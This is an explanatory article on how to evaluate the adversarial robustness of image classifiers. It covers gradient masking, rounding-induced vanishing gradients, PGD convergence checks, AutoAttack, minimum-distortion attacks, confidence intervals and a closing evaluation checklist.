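Raising the number of PGD steps from 10 to 100 was enough to cut the ensemble diversity defense's accuracy from 48% to 0%. A standard PGD-trained network, used as a control, kept 48% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD and triggered none of the six alarms.

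Unrepaired APGD did well on four of the seven, but only with the right loss. The distilled network kept 99% accuracy when APGD used cross-entropy and 0% when it used the ratio of score differences. Cross-entropy worked better on the detector, leaving 3% accuracy compared with 68% for the ratio.

The original test of JPEG compression as a defense used DeepFool, a minimum-distortion attack, on the network without the compression step. DeepFool's examples barely cross the decision boundary of the network they were made for, so they often fail on even a slightly different network. When Pintor and colleagues included the compression in the attack and searched for inputs that the network misclassified with high confidence, accuracy fell to 1%.

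The k-WTA result is still only an upper bound, because two warning signs remained after the repairs. Croce and Hein reached a similar figure using a different method. The Square attack, with ten restarts and twice as many queries, left a k-WTA network with 8.0% accuracy on 500 images.

Pintor and colleagues also ran APGD on six more recent defences, most of them adversarially trained. Even with an unlimited perturbation budget, the attack failed on at least two of ten images for every network, so they called all six evaluations unreliable. Such failures are a warning sign, but they don't measure how many errors an attack has missed.

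That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because an attack can fail at a very large budget and still work well at 8/255. One of the six was a network by Carmon and colleagues. In Croce and Hein's tests, targeted APGD left it with 59.54% accuracy, and adding the other three attacks lowered this only to 59.53%. The gradient-free Square attack alone left 66.6%, so the tests showed no sign of a large group of errors that gradient-based attacks had missed.

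### When rounding removes the gradient

A gradient can vanish without any unusual component in the network, because computers store numbers with limited precision. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{j \neq y} p_j\,\nabla_x z_j,$$

where p_j is the probability of class j and z_j its score. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by m. The wrong class then has a probability of about e⁻ᵐ. In 32-bit arithmetic, p_y rounds to exactly 1 once m exceeds about 17, which removes the first term. Once m exceeds about 104, the probability of the wrong class rounds to 0 as well, and nothing is left for PGD to follow.

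Croce and Hein showed this on a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. With the network's scores at their original scale, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and PGD barely lowered accuracy. Dividing all the scores by a constant made PGD far more effective without changing any predictions.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, turn this into a general repair. An earlier method had divided the scores by the current gap between the two highest, so that the gap always became 1. Yu and colleagues instead recompute the best gap t before every step. While the attack has not yet succeeded, the best gap is the one that maximises

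$$\frac{t}{\Delta}\,\big(1 - p_{\text{top}}(t)\big),$$

where Δ is the gap before scaling and p_top(t) is the probability of the highest-scoring class afterwards. This keeps the useful part of the gradient as large as possible compared with the rounding error. With two classes the expression is proportional to t/(1 + eᵗ), which is largest at t ≈ 1.28. Its value there is only about 3% higher than at 1, so it is no surprise that the new method hardly improves on the old one.

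They tested 30 networks with 100 steps of PGD. The corrected loss lowered the robust accuracy of the network by Atzmon and colleagues from 79.1% to 40.1%. It changed the robust accuracy of the other 29 by less than 4 percentage points, so severe rounding problems seem to be rare among published defences.

Yu and colleagues' claim that rounding also explains the smaller differences is doubtful. The Carlini-Wagner loss uses no exponentials and so avoids most of the problem, yet attacks using it left the network by Carmon and colleagues with 60.5% accuracy, compared with 59.7% for the corrected loss and 61.6% for cross-entropy. Scaling the scores also changes how much weight each wrong class gets in the gradient, as it did for GAIRAT, which could explain a gain of one or two points without any rounding error.

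Ordinary training can produce the same failure. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers with no defence to tell filled from empty bubbles on ballot papers. The task is easy, and the networks became extremely confident. For a ResNet-20 trained on clearly filled and clearly empty bubbles, the gradient was exactly zero at the first PGD step on all 1,000 such images tested. A linear classifier trained on the same data had no zero gradients.

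Two of the warning signs also appeared. Some networks kept part of their accuracy under attacks with an unlimited budget, and on one network APGD's success did not rise steadily with ε. Mahmood and colleagues traced the zeros to limited precision in the final layer and switched to a two-class version of the ratio loss. A failed attack can therefore make even an undefended network look robust.

### Why passing the checks proves little

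Athalye and colleagues warned that their five signs might not cover every case of masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, report that researchers nevertheless began to treat the list as a sufficient test, particularly for defences that add random noise inside the network. They argue that the list is not sufficient, because some defences hide gradients without showing the listed signs.

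In Croce and Hein's results, one of the bilateral adversarial training networks kept 59.1% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy, close to the published 58.6%. It kept 64.2% under Square, so the white-box attack beat the black-box one, as it should. An evaluator with only these two results would have had no reason to suspect an overestimate, but AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 29.4%.

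Short attacks can also make a careful recent defence hard to judge. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compress and rebuild each image before classifying it, and find that compression methods with more realistic output are harder to attack. They tried several adaptive attacks, including one that replaced the gradient of the compression step with that of a trained substitute, and concluded that gradient masking was not the cause. But most of their attacks ran for only ten PGD steps, the same number at which ensemble diversity had looked 48% robust. Their conclusion may be right, but they would need longer attacks to support it.

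An attack can also appear to progress normally on networks with very different robustness. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, some normally and others with PGD at a budget of 0.1 or 0.2. For 3,000 correctly classified images per model, Durgule recorded the loss at each of 20 PGD steps and the angle between successive gradients. Both measurements were similar across the adversarially trained networks, although their robust accuracies differed substantially.

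The number of steps before the first error did distinguish the networks. This is not very surprising, because the share of images that never reach an error is almost the same as robust accuracy under that attack. One independent researcher ran this small study on a single architecture, dataset and type of attack. Its negative result is still a useful caution, because a smoothly rising loss shows that PGD is making progress but is weak evidence of how many errors remain within the budget.

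## How should an adversarially trained model be evaluated?

Attacks give only upper bounds on robust accuracy, so the reliability of a measured figure depends on how hard the evaluator tried to break the model. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers who have just built a defence to try as hard as they can to show that it doesn't work. Their checklist dates from February 2019, and they called it a living document because they expected the common mistakes to change. The attacks they suggest are dated, since AutoAttack, FMN and ALMA all came later, but their reasons for each step still apply. They also warn against following the list mechanically, since a useless defence could pass every item.

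### State what the model should resist

A claim of robustness has to be specific enough for an experiment to contradict it, so it should give the norm, the budget, which wrong predictions count as errors, and what the attacker knows. An example is "at least 50% accuracy under any ℓ∞ change up to 8/255, even if the attacker has the weights." "Robust to adversarial examples" is too vague because it gives no budget, and a large enough change will fool any model.

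The evaluator should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues let the defender keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and the attacker can't extract it by querying the model. The defender can therefore keep new random numbers drawn for each prediction secret, but not a fixed random vector added to the network's output, because an attacker can recover that vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A claim of robustness also shouldn't depend on the attacker running only a few gradient steps, since hardly any real attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

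An evaluation should report accuracy on unaltered images alongside robust accuracy. If attacks are rare and errors under attack do little harm, even a small loss of accuracy on unaltered images may outweigh the gain in robustness. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that the newest robust networks have narrowed the gap with ordinary networks on unaltered images, but the gap is still substantial, especially on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100.

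### Run a standard test at the training budget

The first attack should be AutoAttack, in the norm and at the budget used in training. It has no step size to tune, so nobody can weaken it by accident or pick flattering settings. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) made it the standard test for a public leaderboard, with budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ on ImageNet. The leaderboard's maintainers rerun the test instead of relying on submitted figures.

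AutoAttack's results vary little across random seeds. When Croce and colleagues ran it with four seeds on each of four networks, the standard deviation of robust accuracy was at most 0.018 percentage points. One run on a single GPU took from 1.6 hours for a small ImageNet network with 25% robust accuracy to 15.1 hours for a CIFAR-10 network with 79%.

The software prints a warning if Square, a gradient-free attack, lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient-based attacks left. Croce and colleagues added this warning after testing a k-winners-take-all network, on which Square lowered robust accuracy by more than ten additional points. AutoAttack measured that network's robust accuracy at 18.5%, and running Square with 30 restarts instead of one reduced it to 7.4%. The unstable TRADES networks described earlier would almost certainly trigger the same warning.

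The leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy that any attack has reached, including attacks by outside researchers. For the three CIFAR-10 networks at the top of the ℓ∞ table in 2021, an additional targeted attack lowered the accuracy measured with AutoAttack by at most 0.06 points. For networks like these, another fixed-budget attack is unlikely to change the result much.

### Check that PGD has run for long enough

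An evaluator may still need a separate PGD attack, for instance because the defence requires a different loss. The simplest way to check whether the attack has converged is to double the number of steps. If the longer attack finds more errors, the shorter one had not converged. Carlini and colleagues suggest at least ten random starting points. The evaluator should also run the attack with both cross-entropy and a loss based on score differences, and target specific wrong classes, because each of these choices exposed errors that the others missed on networks discussed earlier.

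A common recommendation is to run PGD for 1,000 steps per image. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo et al., 2025) traces this number to Carlini's *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018), a web page that he has since replaced with the 2019 paper. Most of the steps go to images that PGD will never break, and Doldo and colleagues found a way to skip many of them.

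PGD with a fixed step size and no momentum always makes the same move from the same point, so if it returns to exactly the same altered image, it will repeat the same loop forever and can never succeed. Suppose the step is a quarter of the budget ε and the loss is highest when a certain pixel has changed by 0.6ε. The pixel's total change then alternates between 0.5ε and 0.75ε. Once every other pixel has either settled or started alternating in the same way, the whole image repeats every two steps.

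Doldo and colleagues store a short code for each perturbation PGD produces and stop the attack when a code recurs, which signals a loop. They tested twelve robust networks in ℓ∞ with up to 1,000 steps of size ε/4. Robust accuracy on each network was the same with and without this early stopping. The number of steps fell by 90% to 96% on eight networks and by 42% and 46% on two others. It fell by less than 2% on the last two, both trained on CIFAR-100, because PGD rarely entered a loop before the step limit. Stopping once an image is misclassified also saves time, since PGD needed a median of two or three steps on the images it could fool.

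This makes PGD faster but no stronger. On the CIFAR-10 network by Carmon and colleagues, PGD left 62.0% accuracy, compared with 59.5% for AutoAttack. Doldo and colleagues also claim that PGD often beats APGD, but a fault in their APGD runs seems more likely than a real advantage for PGD. In their tests, which used only cross-entropy loss, PGD beat APGD on five of seven CIFAR networks, by more than ten points on three. But their APGD runs left the Carmon network with 69.4% accuracy, nearly eight points above the 61.6% that Yu and colleagues obtained from 100 steps of PGD with the same loss.

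### Add minimum-distortion attacks in the same norm

Minimum-distortion attacks provide the distances needed to plot the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size, and they sometimes find errors within the training budget that AutoAttack missed. An evaluator should run at least two of them, because every attack tested so far has failed badly on some network.

Scionis and colleagues provide a starting point for choosing them. Their search for the best combination of attacks divided 12,000 queries per image as follows:

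| Norm | Queries given to each attack |
|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero 8,500; PDPGD 3,200; FMN 300 |
| ℓ1 | APGD_min 9,000; PDPGD 2,700; FMN 300 |
| ℓ2 | PDGD 6,100; ALMA 3,000; APGD_min 2,900 |
| ℓ∞ | APGD_min 7,500; PDPGD 3,500; FMN 1,000 |

The attacks should search in different ways, since Carlini and colleagues see little value in running several that are nearly identical. APGD_min searches in mostly the same way as the APGD runs in AutoAttack, so in ℓ∞ an evaluator who has already run AutoAttack would probably learn more from FMN or PDPGD than from APGD_min. (PDGD, which is related to PDPGD, is a primal-dual attack for ℓ2.)

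The attack's implementation needs checking too. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, report that some library versions crash under certain conditions and that others can't use a different ε for each image. Running the attack first on a public network with known results would expose many such faults. Carlini and colleagues also recommend testing any new attack on defences already known to be broken.

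The evaluator then keeps the smallest distance that any attack found for each image and draws the robustness curve from these distances. The minimum should also include AutoAttack's successes, because each one proves that an error exists within the budget. The plot should extend until accuracy reaches zero, so that any failures at huge budgets are visible.

The full set of attacks isn't always necessary. Scionis and colleagues give the example of an established defence tested with 12,000 queries per image and a new candidate tested with 4,000. If the candidate's curve is already lower at every budget, the evaluator can reject it, because more queries can only lower it further. This conclusion holds only for the attacks used, because the established defence's curve is also an upper bound that a new attack could lower.

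### Count failures and misclassified images

Some papers leave out images that the model gets wrong without any attack, instead of counting their distance as zero. This measures robustness only on the images the model gets right. Two networks are then compared on different sets of images, and one that classifies only the easiest images correctly can appear very robust. Including the misclassified images avoids this but mixes ordinary accuracy with robustness. For that reason, Cinà and colleagues consider the area under the curve unfair for comparing networks with different accuracy on unaltered images. Reporting the curve and its starting point lets readers see both accuracy and robustness.

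An image counts as robust at a given budget if a fixed-budget attack fails on it, but the distance to its nearest adversarial example is still unknown. If a minimum-distortion attack fails, the image counts as robust at every budget until another attack breaks it. Evaluators should not drop failures when averaging distances, because an attack that succeeds only on the easiest images would then have the smallest average distance and look strongest.

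Failed attacks can be counted as infinite distances when computing a median, but a single one would make a mean infinite. One solution is to cap every distance at a stated limit and count each failure as that limit.

The earlier comparison of two invented models showed that neither the mean nor the median distance to the nearest error can replace robust accuracy at the training budget. Suppose the budget is 0.5 and the mean distance is 0.6. If every image's nearest error is at 0.6, robust accuracy is 100%, but if nine in ten are at 0.49 and the tenth is at 1.59, it is 10%. A median of 0.6 shows only that robust accuracy at 0.5 is about 50% or higher, provided the median includes misclassified images.

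### Treat other norms as separate claims

Results in other norms need their own budgets and curves. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, a network that Gowal and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ attacks ranks first of 20 CIFAR-10 defences by mean ℓ∞ distance, but 13th in ℓ0, 14th in ℓ1 and 16th in ℓ2. The lower ranks matter to anyone who expects general protection, though they don't refute the ℓ∞ result.

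### Build an adaptive attack for unusual parts

Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of classifier from their leaderboard because no standard test is reliable for them. The first has gradients that are zero almost everywhere, for example because it rounds its inputs. The second classifies images with some randomness, so its prediction for the same image can change between runs, and robust accuracy has to be defined differently. The third solves an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image, so computing its gradients takes a great deal of computation or is impractical. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these rules could discourage research on such defences, and plan to relax them if a reliable standard test appears.

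A defence with any of these parts needs an attack designed for it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested 13 defences. For each one, they first read the paper for reasons why the defence might still be vulnerable, then studied its source code for further ideas and built attacks to test them. Unusual training objectives deserve the same scrutiny, since several of the large overestimates described earlier came from networks with an ordinary design.

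Carlini and colleagues suggest two ways to check whether an attack is failing because it is faulty rather than because the model is robust. If the defence relies on randomness, the evaluator can hold the random numbers constant and attack again. If it combines several components, the evaluator can remove those meant to provide robustness and attack what remains. An attack that still fails in either case is probably faulty.

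Releasing the code and the trained network lets others keep looking for attacks that break the model. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-tested the ICLR 2018 defences, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them.

### Add a proven lower bound where possible

Exact verification, or a certificate from a training method designed to provide one, can prove that the model classifies some images correctly under every perturbation within the budget. The share of test images proved robust in this way is a lower bound on the model's robust accuracy on the test set, and its accuracy under attack is an upper bound. For a small network the two bounds can be equal, as they were for the fully connected MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues verified.

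For large networks trained with PGD, the lower bound is usually far too low to be useful. Croce and colleagues leave certified bounds off their leaderboard for this reason. Carlini and colleagues point out that such a proof also covers only the images tested.

### Use enough images

For a measured robust accuracy p on n randomly chosen images, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

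At 50% robust accuracy, the margin of sampling error is 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 images, 1.4 with 5,000 and 1.0 with 10,000. This is far larger than the variation between AutoAttack's random seeds. The margin covers only the choice of images and doesn't account for misclassifications that the attacks failed to find, which can only make the true robust accuracy lower.

Testing two networks on the same images compares them more precisely than testing each on its own random sample. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, only the first network classifies 40 correctly under attack, and only the second classifies another 20 correctly. The first network then leads by two points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. With separate random samples, the margin would be about 4.4 points at 50% robust accuracy, so a two-point lead could easily be due to chance. For ImageNet, Croce and colleagues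 publish a fixed list of 5,000 images for everyone to use. They also fix the software versions, because different versions changed accuracy on unaltered images by up to 0.16 points, or eight images.

### A worked evaluation

As an invented example, suppose a network was trained at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. An evaluator attacks ten images with three minimum-distortion attacks, A, B and C, and also runs AutoAttack at 0.5. The network misclassifies image 1 without an attack, and AutoAttack causes it to misclassify images 2, 3, 4 and 6.

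| Image | A | B | C | Smallest of the three | After adding AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.57 | failed | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.77 | failed | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.88 | failed | 0.83 | 0.83 |
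| 9 | 1.10 | 1.02 | failed | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1.25 | failed | failed | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Each of the three attacks alone leaves seven images correct at 0.5. They don't break the same images, however, and the smallest distances leave only six. AutoAttack then breaks image 6, which all three had missed at this budget. The last column gives the combined curve:

| Budget | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
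|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 90% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 20% | 0% |

The same evaluation could leave readers with very different impressions, depending on what the evaluator reports:

| Reported figure | Value | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance under A, without image 1 | 0.74 | Errors typically lie well outside the budget |
| Mean distance under C, successes only, without image 1 | 0.51 | C is the strongest attack (B's mean is 0.64) |
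| Robust accuracy at 0.5 under any one of the three attacks | 70% | Most images are safe at the training budget |
| Median of the last column | 0.54 | The typical error is just outside the budget |
| Robust accuracy at 0.5 under all attacks | 50% | Half the images are unsafe at the training budget |
| The whole combined curve | 90% falling to 0% | Half fail within the budget, and a fifth survive at twice the budget |

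The conclusion about C is wrong because C failed on five of the nine images that the network classifies correctly. The 70% figure is at least 20 points too high. The first mean accurately summarizes what A found, but it doesn't measure how many errors lie within 0.5.

If a verifier then proved that images 7 to 10 have no error within 0.5 but ran out of time on image 5, true robust accuracy on these ten images would be 40% or 50%. Ten images are far too few for a general claim, because with five survivors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 76%.

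### One budget or the whole curve?

Researchers disagree about which result to use when ranking defences. Croce and colleagues favour one fixed test at one budget. This lets readers compare networks trained in very different ways. RobustBench, for example, lists networks trained on DDN and MMA examples in the same ℓ2 table as PGD-trained ones. A fixed test also leaves designers little room to tune it in their own favour, and it evaluates a network under the norm and budget it was trained for.

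Scionis and colleagues object that the ranking depends on the budget, and that AutoAttack doesn't show how far its result is from the best that known attacks could achieve. They prefer the DOI, their area score described earlier. Carlini and colleagues had already recommended plotting the curve, mainly to notice failing attacks.

Ranking models by the curve has drawbacks because its height depends on which attacks are combined, and an area score also depends on how it weights the budgets. Equal weights can reward protection against changes large enough to alter what a person sees in the image. A fixed test also involves a choice, but everyone can see what was chosen. The main danger of a fixed test is that designers gradually fit their defences to AutoAttack, which is why Croce and colleagues invite outside researchers to submit stronger attacks.

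The curve of accuracy against perturbation size includes an estimate of robust accuracy at ε, so an evaluator doesn't have to choose between the two. Robust accuracy at the training budget, measured against all the attacks together, is the right test of what fixed-budget training is meant to achieve. The full curve should be reported too, because it shows how quickly protection declines as perturbations grow.

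### Checklist

1. State the norm, the budget, what counts as an error and what the attacker knows.
2. Report accuracy on unaltered images.
3. Run AutoAttack at the training budget and follow up any warning.
4. For any separate PGD attack, use several losses and at least ten starting points, and double the steps until the result stops changing.
5. Run at least two different minimum-distortion attacks in the same norm, using implementations checked on a network with known results.
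6. Keep the smallest distance for each image across all attacks. Count misclassified images as zero and never drop failures.
7. Plot the whole curve and mark the training budget on it.
8. Report other norms separately, with their own budgets.
9. Design an adaptive attack for any unusual component or training objective.
10. Add a proven lower bound if the network allows one.
11. Give the number of images and a confidence interval, and release the code and the trained network.
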